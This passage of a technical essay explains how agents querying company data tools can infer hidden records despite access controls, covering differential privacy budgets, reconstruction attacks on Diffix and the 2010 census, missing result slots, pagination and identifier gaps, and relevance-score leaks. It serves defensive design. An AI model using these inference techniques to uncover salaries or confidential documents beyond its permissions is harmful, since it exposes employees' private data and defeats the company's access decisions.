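Denning proposed making the sample depend on the set of matching records, so that every wording of a question gets the same answer. An agent could still split the group by age, then by site, then by grade, and add up the parts each time to get a new estimate for the whole group. Denning suggested monitoring queries for such patterns. Differential privacy addresses the problem more directly by limiting what all the answers together can reveal.

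### Small groups in agent tools

Minimum group sizes remain in use. AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* lets a dataset's owner set the minimum number of people behind each row of results, from 2 to 100,000. *Aggregation policies*, a page in the manual for the cloud data platform Snowflake, warns that a malicious user with enough queries could still work out a value from an individual row. Snowflake recommends the feature for partners the owner already trusts, and advises owners to review how those partners use the data.

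Trust is harder to rely on when an agent writes the queries. Suppose the engineer asks why average pay in legal is so high. A competent agent might recalculate the average without the most senior post, the director's, as a normal check for an outlier. From the two averages and the headcounts, the engineer can work out the director's salary, although neither the engineer nor the agent set out to find it. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security study of six systems that analyse databases with language models, warns that conventional access control may miss leakage that builds up over several permitted queries.

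A designer can close some simpler gaps. The threshold should count people instead of rows, because twelve rows in a payroll table may be one person's monthly payments. AWS counts distinct people, while Snowflake counts rows unless the owner specifies which column identifies a person. The tool should also restrict calculations inside a total, because a query can cover all 100 employees but count every salary except the director's as zero, so the total is the director's salary. AWS blocks such conditions by default. But it does not enforce the threshold on simple counts from a single table, so the owner has to restrict the available filters separately.

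Hiding a small group's figures in a table doesn't protect them if the reader can work them out from the totals. If a tool gives the headcount and payroll of the whole company and of every department except one with three staff, subtraction reveals the missing department's headcount and payroll. Census agencies deal with this by hiding additional cells, which Denning and Schlorer call complementary suppressions.

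None of these repairs stops a tracker. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both keep individual records completely secret and give exact statistics for arbitrary groups. For many agent tools, arbitrary groups are the easiest of these to give up. The company could divide its staff into fixed blocks, such as departments, merge the smallest ones, and let agents combine blocks but never split them. An agent could then ask any number of questions about one version of the data without isolating anybody.

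The company would lose every breakdown that cuts across the blocks, such as pay by sex. Adam and Wortmann report that in sparse databases this method, called partitioning, can remove more than half the information. It can also reveal a salary when the data changes. If legal grows from 12 to 13 staff between two reports and nobody else's pay changes, the increase in its payroll is the new employee's salary. Chin and Özsoyoğlu proposed holding back changes until a block has at least two of them, so the figures are sometimes out of date.

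If agents need to choose their own filters, the company has to give up exact answers instead. AWS recommends differential privacy and a limit on how often anyone can query the data. Its customers cannot currently combine differential privacy with its minimum group sizes.

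## Noisy counts and privacy budgets

A tool that adds random noise to its counts can let agents choose any filter, because no single answer is exact. The protection this gives depends on how large the noise is and how many counts an agent can collect.

### How much noise prevents reconstruction

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out this relationship in 2003. In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as whether that person is on a redundancy list. Each query specifies a group, and the tool returns roughly how many people in it have their bit set to 1. The attacker knows enough about everyone to specify any group but doesn't know anybody's bit.

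Suppose the attacker asks about all 2ⁿ possible groups and every answer is within *E* of the truth. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that the attacker can then recover all but at most 4*E* of the secrets by picking any set of guesses whose counts are also within *E* of every answer. If the guesses were wrong about more than 4*E* people, more than 2*E* of the mistakes would be of one kind, such as leaving off people who are on the list. One query covers exactly those people. Their true count and the count implied by the guesses would differ by more than 2*E*, which is impossible because both are within *E* of the tool's answer.

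With errors of up to 5% of *n*, the attacker therefore recovers at least 80% of the secrets. Nobody could run this attack on a real database, because a database of just 100 people would take more than 10³⁰ queries.

Dinur and Nissim's other attack is practical but needs more accurate answers. It uses on the order of *n* log² *n* random queries. If the error in the answers is o(√*n*), meaning that its ratio to √*n* shrinks to zero as *n* grows, the attack guesses only o(*n*) entries wrong, so the share of the database it gets wrong also shrinks to zero.

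*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) cut the number of queries to *n*. Its proof implies that if every answer is within *E* of the truth, the attacker is wrong about at most 36*E*² people. In a firm with 1,024 employees, answers within 1 of the truth would let an agent learn the redundancy status of at least 988 people from 1,024 queries, which would take 52 days at 20 queries a day. With errors of up to 3, the agent could be wrong about as many as 324 people, and with errors of up to 6, the proof gives no guarantee.

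Making an occasional answer wildly inaccurate does little to protect the data. Cohen and colleagues note that efficient reconstruction still works if only 75% of the answers are accurate. They also warn that a tool can prevent reconstruction without protecting privacy. Suppose a tool computes every answer from the same randomly chosen half of the records. No attacker could recover 75% of the secrets, because half of them don't affect the answers, but the tool might reveal everything about the half it uses.

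### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed in 2006, limits what the answers can reveal about any one record. Take two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in a single record. A tool *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

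Alder and Birch are such a pair, because they differ in one hidden document. Noninterference would require identical answers at both companies, but differential privacy allows the probability of any given answer to differ by a factor of up to e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε is 0.1. With that ε, an engineer who initially thought the two companies equally likely could be at most 52.5% sure of being at Alder after seeing the answer.

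Changing one record changes a count by at most 1, so a tool can meet this condition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at *x* is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|*x*|).

This is called the Laplace mechanism. Shifting the curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is what the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε. When ε is 0.1, that is about 14, and 95% of answers fall within 30 of the true count. Noise of that size hardly matters for a count of 5,000, but a count of 1 might come back as 20 or −15.

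### Why the tool needs a budget

Suppose an agent asks the same question 100 times and the tool draws fresh noise each time. Averaging *k* independent errors divides their standard deviation by √*k*, so the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of about 1.4 instead of 14. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) gives the standard rule that the privacy losses (ε) of separate answers add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 each have a total ε of 10. The factor e^ε is then about 22,000, which is large enough to allow near certainty about the hidden data.

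That factor is a worst case. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, an agent with one answer could tell a count of 0 from a count of 1 only about 64% of the time. But averaging 10,000 answers with independent noise would reduce the standard deviation to 0.014, and the agent would almost never be wrong. Without a limit on the total, noise delays the agent but doesn't stop it.

The limit is called a privacy budget. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.1 per answer, the tool stops after 10 answers. It could instead divide the budget among more queries, but each answer would be noisier. If *k* queries share a total budget of ε equally, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of √2 × *k*/ε, which is about 141 for 100 queries on a budget of 1.

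Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022) show in *QuerySnout* that a large budget gives little protection. They identified the best possible attack on noisy counts, in which the attacker spends the whole budget on one question about one person, and tested it on three datasets. The table compares the attack's accuracy with the limit that the definition sets. A random guess would be right half the time. They calculated the accuracy for a budget of 0.1 and measured the rest.

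| Total ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Accuracy of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 69–70% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96% |
| 10 | 99.995% | More than 99% |

A tool can save some of its budget by storing each noisy answer and returning it whenever an agent repeats the query. The agent learns nothing new from the repeat, so it uses none of the budget. As with Denning's random samples, an agent can get around this by rewording the question, such as by asking about legal staff over the age of 15. The privacy guarantee still holds if the tool deducts both answers from its budget, but without a budget, the agent can collect as many noisy answers as it likes.

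### The attacks on Diffix

Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak, was meant to make privacy budgets unnecessary. It sat between analysts and a database and answered unlimited queries with relatively little noise. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked. For each condition in a query, Diffix added two random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. One depended only on the wording of the condition, while the other also depended on which people the query selected. A count with three conditions therefore had noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Repeating a query produced the same noise, so averaging the answers did not remove it. Diffix also withheld counts of very small groups, using a threshold that varied randomly around 4.

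The weakness was that the noise depended on the data. Suppose an attacker knows enough about Bob to single him out and wants to know whether he has a certain illness. The attacker requests two counts of people with the illness, one for a group that includes Bob and one for the same group without him. If Bob doesn't have the illness, both queries select the same people, so most of the noise is identical and cancels out when the counts are subtracted. If he does, the selections differ by one person and Diffix draws new noise. The noise could easily hide a difference of 1 between the counts, but the attacker can tell whether Bob is ill from how much of the noise cancels.

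Gadotti and colleagues' stronger attack repeats the comparison, adding conditions that don't change who is selected. The difference between the two counts stays almost constant if Bob is healthy and fluctuates if he is ill.

The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Diffix, built from its published description, using four datasets of between 690 and 2 million records. The attacker knew between 6 and 40 facts about each target, depending on the dataset, and tried to infer a yes-or-no secret. The attack found the right answer for 87% to 97% of targets, with a median of 304 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries could be used on 55% of people and was right for 92% of them. A limit of 20 queries a day would delay that version by only a day. The need for prior knowledge is a bigger obstacle, although an agent inside a company may find much of it in the staff directory.

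Aircloak acknowledged an earlier, weaker version of the attack but said the data it had analysed rarely met the necessary conditions. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the stronger version, which itself checks whether the conditions are suitable. In October 2018, Aloni Cohen and Nissim disclosed an attack that applied the 2003 theory to Diffix and could recover everybody's secret perfectly. The attack used certain database functions to select nearly random groups of people, so Aircloak restricted those functions.

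### Automated attacks

Gadotti and colleagues had to study Diffix closely to find its weakness. Creţu and colleagues say such work can take experts months, and they automated it with a program called QuerySnout. The program starts with 100 random sets of 100 queries and tries them on copies of the protected system, loaded with practice data where the secret is already known. It trains a simple statistical model to predict the secret from the answers. It then keeps the sets that give the best predictions, makes small random changes to them and tries again, for up to 200 rounds.

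QuerySnout's attacks on Diffix were right 78% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 73% to 77% for an attack designed by experts. Against TableBuilder, a system from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, QuerySnout was right about 85% of the time, while the better of two expert attacks was right 57% to 78% of the time. With 10 queries instead of 100, QuerySnout was still 69% accurate against Diffix on one dataset. When the attacker knew the whole database except the target's secret, accuracy rose to about 90% for Diffix and 98% for TableBuilder.

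QuerySnout isn't a language model, and it chooses all its queries before it sees any answers from the real system. Creţu and colleagues expect attacks that adapt to earlier answers to be stronger, and agents routinely adapt this way. But QuerySnout trained on thousands of sample databases protected by copies of the target's software, which an agent would not normally have when doing office work. The results are better evidence of what a determined attacker can automate than of what an agent will discover by chance. A company could run a similar search on its own tools before giving agents access to them.

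### The 2010 census

An attacker can infer hidden data without choosing the queries if an organisation publishes enough answers. The US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for individual census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. To protect people's data, it swapped some households' records between areas and then published only totals.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of published tables. They treated each total as an equation and used a computer to find records that satisfied all the equations. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For one block in Alabama, only one set of 16 records fits the tables.

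They found the same for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, when ages were grouped into 38 bands. An attacker can prove this from the published tables alone. Nationwide, at most 20% of the reconstructed records could differ from the Bureau's swapped records.

Critics dispute whether this harmed anyone's privacy. Some, including Ruggles and Van Riper, argue that the method is no better than guessing. Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer question reconstruction because many different sets of records may fit the same tables. The proof of uniqueness rules this out for the 97 million people, but not for everyone else. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), which defends the Bureau's change of method, concedes that reconstruction alone is not a disclosure, because the records have no names.

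The objection about guessing is harder to dismiss, because if nearly everyone in a block is white, anyone can guess a resident's race correctly without the census. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block, for whom that guess is always wrong. In the exactly reconstructed blocks, an attacker who already had names, addresses, sexes and ages could infer the census answers of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. Most of the researchers were current or former Bureau staff defending its decision to change methods, but they published the programs and inputs for the reconstruction so that others could check it.

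The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues concluded that the alternatives (suppression and heavier swapping) would have either failed to protect people or made the figures too inaccurate for drawing voting districts.

The US government has since reversed this policy. A Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June 2026 and bans noise in new statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Census Bureau must now use coarser categories and, as a last resort, withhold figures. It attributes the change to concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

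The order settles a dispute about priorities, but it doesn't show that noise fails to protect privacy. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen say the order would bring the review of data releases closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. It also blames the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the survey's latest five-year estimates in January 2027. It also plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 for public comment on its methods for the 2030 census.

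### Limits for agent tools

The ban doesn't affect company databases, but differential privacy has other limitations there. Its guarantee applies to one record at a time, and many secrets involve several records. With an ε of 0.1, a noisy count hides a single document about redundancies well. But if there were 40 such hidden documents instead of none, an agent that treated any count above 20 as a sign of a redundancy programme would be right about 93% of the time.

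For a group of *g* records, the factor in the definition becomes e^(*g*ε). A secret project with 500 files would stand out even more clearly than the redundancy programme. To protect the whole project as strongly as it protects a single file, the tool would need 500 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 7,000, which would make the count useless in a store of 1,000 documents.

A designer therefore has to decide what the guarantee should protect. *DPSQL+* (2026), a software library for querying databases with differential privacy, covers all of one person's records together and sets a minimum group size. That suits payroll data, but it doesn't help with a project whose files belong to many people.

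Differential privacy also protects statistics, not the documents a tool returns. An agent summarising a contract needs the actual text, so the company still has to control who can open the file. Dwork writes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that the idea arose for cases where privacy is still difficult even after access control has been solved.

Researchers have extended this method to written answers by adding randomness as a language model composes a reply from private documents, so that no one document has much influence. By design, the reply can't reliably repeat a fact that appears in only one document, though employees often want such facts. Writing replies this way also uses up the privacy budget quickly. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) proposes a system that relies on the model's public knowledge where it can and uses the privacy budget to draw on private documents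 only when it needs to.

An agent that requests 40 counts at an ε of 0.1 each needs a total privacy budget of 4. If its budget is 1, it will run out after 10 counts. Renewing the budget every month would let it continue, but twelve monthly budgets of 1 add up to 12 if the records stay the same. Agents also waste budget checking figures that look odd, as noisy figures often do. A separate budget for each account offers less protection if users pool their answers.

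Recent systems aim to make better use of each privacy budget. In tests on a standard set of business queries, DPSQL+ answered substantially more queries than existing libraries with the same total budget. *PIMENTO* (2026), a system for asking questions about text, has a language model propose queries and tries them on a synthetic database first. It favours queries whose results agree with those of other candidates and penalises those whose answers depend too heavily on individual records. This suits agents, which could test queries on synthetic data and save the budget for the final one. With either system, a long-running agent will still use up its budget eventually.

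A company can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the counts in advance. It could add noise once to a table showing the number of documents in each department, then let agents read the stored table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget. Agents could not choose their own filters. Each update would also use more of the budget, so the table would work best for figures that need updating only a few times a year.

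## Result limits, page gaps and missing result slots

Even if a company's search tool returns documents without any figures, an agent can still count the documents it receives. Many search tools return a fixed number of results, so an agent that expects five and gets two has reason to wonder whether three were withheld.

### Missing slots

A top-*k* search scores documents by how well they fit a query and returns the *k* best. Each of the *k* places in the answer is a result slot. Suppose the engineer's agent searches for redundancies in engineering, with *k* = 5. The tool ranks all 1,000 documents, takes the top five, then removes three that the engineer doesn't have permission to see. The agent receives only two results, so it can infer that three of the five best matches were hidden.

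This is filtering after ranking, which database researchers call post-filtering. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) write it as *P*(*Q*(*D*)), meaning that the database runs the query *Q* on all its data *D*, then applies the access policy *P* to the result. The agent receives no hidden text, but the number of results it receives depends on hidden documents.

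With five result slots, the number of empty slots can range from zero to five. These six possible values give at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information per query. The count doesn't include hidden documents that ranked sixth or lower.

The meaning of an empty slot depends on the kind of search. A keyword search returns only documents that contain words from the query, so it may return two results because only two documents match. The agent can't be sure that anything is missing unless it knows how many results someone with full access would get.

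A vector search turns the query and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents closest to the query. Every document is at some distance from the query, so the search fills all five slots even when no document is relevant. Fewer than five results therefore suggests that the tool removed something, but the removed documents may have little to do with the query. In the engineer's company, 40% of documents are hidden. If they were scattered through the rankings at random, three or more of the top five would be hidden about 32% of the time, and all five only 1% of the time. An empty answer is thus much better evidence than a short one that the hidden documents relate to the query.

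Software bugs can also cause a search to return too few results. *Insufficient number of hits for nested knn queries with efficient filter*, a bug report for the open-source search engine OpenSearch, describes a user who requested 38 results and got 6, although 232 documents passed the filter. Requesting 10,000 returned all 232. An agent would have been wrong to infer from the first search that 32 documents were hidden.

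Developers tend to treat short result lists as a problem of search quality. *knn prefiltering*, a page in the manual for another search engine, Manticore Search, recommends filtering after the search if an application can tolerate fewer than *k* results. Schaer (2026), in *Why does my vector search return nothing when I add a filter?*, describes developers who build a working search, add a line that limits results to the user's own organisation, and find that the search returns nothing. The cause is the same as in the engineer's company, but the usual complaint is that users miss documents they are allowed to read.

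One reason to filter results after the search is to save storage. *HoneyBee* (2025), a paper on access control in vector databases, explains that a separate index for each user or role takes more storage, while a shared index filtered afterwards makes queries slower or less complete. Shared indexes are common, and *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for document search, cites a test in which late filtering exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries.

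### Where to make the cut

A tool can filter late without leaving empty slots if it ranks everything, removes the hidden documents and then cuts the list to five. According to a reply in *Question about the implementation principle of post-filtering query for sparse vectors*, a thread on the forum for the search engine Elasticsearch, Elasticsearch's post-filter works in this order for the type of query discussed there. If a query finds ten documents and the filter removes five, a user who set a limit of two still gets two.

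In the engineer's search, assuming at least five readable documents match, the order of the steps has these effects:

| Order of steps | Results | How hidden documents can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all, cut to five, filter | 2 | They take up slots |
| Rank all, filter, cut to five | 5 | They can change scores and response time |
| Filter, rank, cut to five | 5 | Not at all, if the scores and response time also ignore them |

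The last two orders return the same documents if each document's score depends only on its own text and the query, because removing documents from a ranked list doesn't change the order of those that remain. But many scoring formulas also use statistics about the whole collection, and with those formulas the two orders can give different results.

The third order is filtering before ranking, or *Q*(*P*(*D*)). Only this order can pass the two-company test without further repairs, because the search never processes the hidden documents. Espiritu and Cash conclude that late filtering is fundamentally flawed when users can write complex queries. They base this on attacks that use response times and ranking scores, so moving the cut would not answer their objection.

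Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also call late filtering the easiest method to build and the weakest. They worry that the store has already returned the forbidden text, so one failed check would pass it to the model. For the most sensitive documents, they prefer separate collections, which a search cannot cross. The engineer's company could keep board minutes and payroll files in a separate index, but this would require more storage and merging results for people allowed to read both indexes.

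### Fetching more than the agent asked for

Vector databases often can't rank everything before filtering because, to save time, they use an approximate index that finds a limited number of close documents and never scores the rest. A common workaround is over-fetching, where the tool retrieves more candidates than it needs, filters them and returns the best *k* that remain.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, give the exact condition for this to fail. If the tool fetches α*k* candidates and a share *h* of them is hidden, α*k*(1 − *h*) remain. That is fewer than *k* when

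*h* > 1 − 1/α.

A result list with five slots has empty slots if more than five of ten candidates are hidden. With 20 candidates, it has empty slots only if more than 15 are hidden.

The average share of hidden documents is therefore a poor guide to how often answers will be short. Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a collection and fetched twice as many candidates as they needed. When they chose the hidden documents at random, 0.7% of answers were short. This rose to 8% when the hidden documents clustered by topic, and to 26% when the researchers chose them to match the test queries. Fetching four times as many candidates eliminated short answers in all three cases. Their hidden documents were new items awaiting a safety check, but the arithmetic is the same for documents hidden by permissions. They measured how complete the answers were, not what a user could infer from them.

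Confidential documents usually cluster by topic, since a company is likely to restrict nearly everything about redundancies but nearly nothing about product specifications. A curious engineer will also ask about the restricted topics, so the 0.7% figure is too optimistic for this case.

Over-fetching makes short answers rarer but more revealing. If the tool fetches 20 candidates and returns two, 18 of the 20 closest documents are hidden. If 40% of the company's documents were hidden at random, the chance of any short answer would be about one in 3,000. Without over-fetching, the chance of losing three or more slots would be 32%. An agent that knows how many candidates the tool fetches can treat a short answer as strong evidence that the company is hiding documents on that topic. The tool could keep fetching until it fills every slot, but the extra work might make the response measurably slower.

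### Short pages and totals that don't add up

Pagination divides a long list of results into pages. An agent asks for the first 20 results, then the next 20, usually by giving a starting position called an offset. Mixpeek, a company that sells search software, gives the example of a tool that finds 20 results, drops the 7 that the user isn't allowed to see and shows the remaining 13.

A series of short pages reveals more than a single short answer, because it also shows roughly where the hidden documents ranked. If the first three pages contain 13, 18 and 20 documents, the hidden ones are concentrated near the top, so they fit the query well. In a list sorted by date, the gaps would show when the company was producing confidential documents.

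Mixpeek points out that the total may also come from the unfiltered list. If a page shows "20 results" but lists only 13, the agent can subtract to find that 7 documents are hidden. ServiceNow's record lists revealed the number of hidden records in the same way. A page count gives only a range. At 20 results a page, "Page 1 of 4" means there are between 61 and 80 matches, so if the agent reads every page and receives 45 documents, between 16 and 35 are hidden.

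Filling each page with readable documents still reveals how many were skipped if the offset refers to the full list. To show 20 readable documents, the tool may have to go through 27. If it then returns 28 as the next position instead of 21, the agent learns that the tool skipped seven. The tool should number only readable documents, or give the agent an encrypted marker that it can send back to get the next page but can't interpret.

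Short pages also cause ordinary errors, because programs that read paginated results often assume that the first page that isn't full is the last and stop there. An agent that does this after receiving 13 documents will miss everything on later pages, including documents the engineer is allowed to read. Designers therefore have a reason to fix short pages even if they care only about accurate answers.

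### Gaps in identifiers

Many systems number records in order of creation. If the agent can read documents 1041, 1042 and 1045, it may suspect that 1043 and 1044 exist and are hidden. The gap appears even if the search tool removes hidden documents before filling each page, because the numbers are part of the readable documents.

The agent can also estimate how many records there are. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after the Allies' use of serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. If *k* is now the number of identifiers the agent has seen and *m* is the highest, the standard estimate of the total is

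*m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

Suppose the agent sees records numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. It can estimate the highest record number as 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74. The 56 missing numbers below 60 form four gaps with an average length of 14, and the best guess is that another gap of that length lies above 60.

Four identifiers are too few for a precise estimate. If the true total were 74, estimates from random samples of four would have a standard deviation of about 15. The one-sided 95% confidence interval for the total, based on this sample, runs from 60 to 125.

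The formula also assumes that numbering starts at 1 and rises in steps of one, and that the agent's records are a random sample. Permissions rarely produce a random sample. If the engineer can read only documents from a project that ended last year, the highest readable number may be far below the latest one.

Deleted records cause a different error, because the formula estimates how many numbers the system has issued, not how many records still exist. If the company has deleted a third of its records, an estimate of 74 corresponds to about 49 that remain. Some databases also skip numbers when saving a record fails. Document 1043 may never have existed, so a gap between two identifiers is weaker evidence of a hidden document than an empty result slot.

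An agent that can create records can measure their rate of growth directly by comparing the numbers assigned to its own records. If it receives number 5,210 on Monday and 5,260 on Friday, the system issued 49 numbers in between. Some may belong to failed or deleted records, so 49 is an upper limit on the number of new records, but the agent could still notice a sudden rise from week to week.

Long random identifiers remove the numbering gaps that let an agent estimate how many documents are hidden. Numbering each department's documents separately helps less, because anyone who can read some of a department's documents can still estimate how many others it has. Companies that need consecutive numbers, for example on invoices, can show agents a random identifier and keep the official number in a field that only the accounts team can read.

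### The onewayglass demonstration

*onewayglass*, an open-source program published in August 2026, demonstrates missing slots and a possible fix. Its test collection contains 35 invented documents from an organisation with five departments. The attacker is an engineer who is allowed to read 13 of them. The engineer runs 15 queries on subjects such as redundancies and acquisitions, worded as an ordinary employee might type them.

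The first version of the search ranks all the documents, takes the top five and removes those that the user isn't allowed to read. Hidden documents matched 13 of the 15 queries, and the project reports that the attacker inferred the exact number of hidden matches every time. Across all the queries, the engineer lost 23 slots to 17 different hidden documents, though the attacker would not know that some of the 23 were repeats.

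The project ran the queries for other readers to check that permissions caused the losses. The engineering director, who can read 20 documents, and the personnel director, who can read 14, each lost 18 slots. The chief executive, who can read everything, lost none.

The second version filters before ranking. If fewer than five readable documents match, it pads the answer with other readable documents, so the reader always gets five.

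| | Filtering after ranking | Filtering first, then padding |
|---|---|---|
| Queries whose count revealed hidden matches | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Hidden documents revealed | 17 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Median search time | 7.29 microseconds | 10.83 microseconds |

Recall is the share of the documents a reader should have received that the search returned. It was higher in the more private search because hidden documents no longer took result slots that readable ones could use.

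The extra time comes with more permission checks, 35 per query instead of 5. That is trivial for 35 documents, but according to the project, a collection of a million would need an index divided by permission. The collection is small and was built to make the attack possible, so the results show how the mechanism works but not how often real systems leak.

The project also tested for a timing leak, using seven repeats of 2,000 runs. Searches with more padding were faster by a median of 1.8 microseconds, because adding documents from a prepared list takes less work than scoring matches. The median signal-to-noise ratio was 0.73, above the project's threshold of 0.5 for a detectable difference, though individual repeats ranged from 0.42 to 1.12. Network delays ordinarily vary by far more than 1.8 microseconds, so a remote agent would need very many measurements to detect the difference.

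### Whether off-topic padding gives the secret away

After its tests of the count succeeded, the *onewayglass* project reported a more serious failure. The engineer searches for redundancies and gets five documents, none of which mentions them. According to the project, the engineer then knows that every matching document is hidden. The project scores this inference as correct for all 15 queries and says that it fully restores the original leak.

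That conclusion is too pessimistic if the answer depends only on the query and the readable documents. Suppose the company deleted all 22 hidden documents and the engineer ran the same searches. The tool would return the same five documents each time, and by the same reasoning the engineer would infer the same hidden matches, even though none existed. The padded answer passes the noninterference test because it is the same whether or not the hidden documents exist.

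Every matching document must be hidden, but this is also true when no documents match. To conclude that a redundancy plan exists, the engineer must already believe that something matched. That belief looks like a discovery in the test because the project chose queries about subjects with hidden documents. Someone who guessed "there is a hidden match" for every query, without running any searches, would have been right 13 times out of 15.

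The engineer learns that none of the documents they are allowed to read discusses redundancies. That absence may be a hint in a company where people normally write about everything, but the engineer is inferring it from material they are allowed to read, like the meeting minutes that mentioned a headcount review.

The project's comparison of readers can't settle the matter, because it changes who is searching but leaves the hidden documents in place. A proper check would compare the same reader's results with and without those documents. Researchers could try this on a larger scale with *clearance bench*, a synthetic collection of 4,000 documents and 240 queries in which inferring a document's existence counts as a separate kind of leak. Its creators have not published results.

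The last condition to check is whether hidden documents can affect the order of the readable results. *onewayglass* ranks documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to words that few documents contain. Its documentation says that it ranks only the 13 readable documents, but not whether it counts words across those 13 or all 35. If it uses all 35, a hidden document about redundancies could change the weight of "redundancy" and so reorder the readable results.

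For 11 of the 15 test queries, no readable document shares a word with the query, so every readable document scores zero whatever the weights are. The engineer gets only padding, and its order reveals nothing as long as the prepared list ignores hidden documents. The claim of a full leak is therefore wrong for these queries, however the program counts words. For the other four, noninterference depends on the counting method, because the word statistics could affect the order of the matching documents.

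The project tried to disguise the padding by choosing documents that shared words with the query. This had no effect, and 69 of the 75 results were still recognisable as padding. The chief executive could get plausible padding for all 15 queries, the engineer for 4 and a contractor for 3. The project regards this as a basic flaw, because plausible padding is least available to the readers with the most hidden from them. But the engineer can infer from recognisable padding only that few documents they can read match the query, so a better disguise would not protect any hidden data.

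The same reasoning applies to the timing difference, which depends on the number of readable matches. But the program checks permissions on every document, so the total search time should grow with the whole collection, including the hidden part, and could in principle reveal its size.

### Comparing two accounts

Padding is useful against someone who can see how many results different people get. Suppose the company logs the number of results for each search but not their contents, and the technician who maintains the log can't read engineering or personnel files. Without padding, the log shows that a search for "redundancy" returned no documents to the engineer and four to the head of personnel. The technician learns that four documents about redundancies exist and that engineers can't see them.

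Filtering before ranking doesn't prevent this, because both counts are correct for the person searching. With padding, both entries show five. Padding also helps if the engineer asks a colleague in personnel how many results they got. The colleague would probably refuse to read out the titles but might see no harm in giving a number.

This protection works only if the observer sees nothing but the count. *onewayglass* labels each padded result so that a program can ignore it, and a log that recorded those labels would reveal the original numbers. The label tells the engineer nothing new, because the engineer could recognise the padding by reading it. The count can also vary for readers with very little access, since someone allowed to read only ten documents can't get twelve results. That reveals the limits of their own access, but not what the other documents contain.

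Padding gives agents extra documents to read, and they may mistake these for evidence. An agent that asks about a delayed product and gets one relevant report and four unrelated ones could include the unrelated ones in its summary. The labels reduce this risk if the agent's software removes padded results before the model reads them. If nobody outside the search can compare counts, the company gains nothing from padding and can return only the readable matches.

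## Search ranking and relevance scores

A search tool that fills every result slot with readable documents still sorts them by relevance score, and some tools also return the scores. If the scoring formula uses statistics about the whole collection, hidden documents can change the scores of readable ones and sometimes their order.

### How hidden documents lower a visible score

Most keyword search engines use a version of TF-IDF, which stands for term frequency and inverse document frequency. The term frequency, tf, is the number of times a word appears in a document. The document frequency, df, is the number of documents in the index that contain the word. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues (2017), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, give this simple version for an index of *N* documents:

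score = tf × (1 + log(*N*/(df + 1))).

The part in brackets gives more weight to rare words, which say more about what the user wants.

Suppose the engineer can read only one document that contains "redundancy", a specification that uses the word once to describe a backup pump. The index holds 1,000 documents. With natural logarithms, the specification's score for a search on "redundancy" depends on the hidden documents as follows:

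| Hidden documents containing "redundancy" | Document frequency | Score of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.81 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.30 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.42 |
| 40 | 41 | 4.17 |

If the redundancy plan is the only hidden document at Alder that contains that word, the specification scores 6.81 there and 7.21 at Birch. The search fails the two-company test, even though it returns no hidden text and leaves no slot empty.

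An agent needs a baseline to interpret the score, and the score of a word that appears in only one document provides it. The gap between the two scores is log((df + 1)/2), where df is the document frequency of the word being tested, so the agent doesn't need to know *N*. A gap of 3.04 corresponds to a document frequency of 41, which means that 40 hidden documents contain the word.

An agent that can save notes to the index can create its own baseline, and a read-only agent can still compare results from the same search on different days. If the specification's score falls from 6.81 to 6.30 overnight and no readable document has changed, more hidden documents probably contain "redundancy", because the company would otherwise have to delete 40% of the index to cause the same drop.

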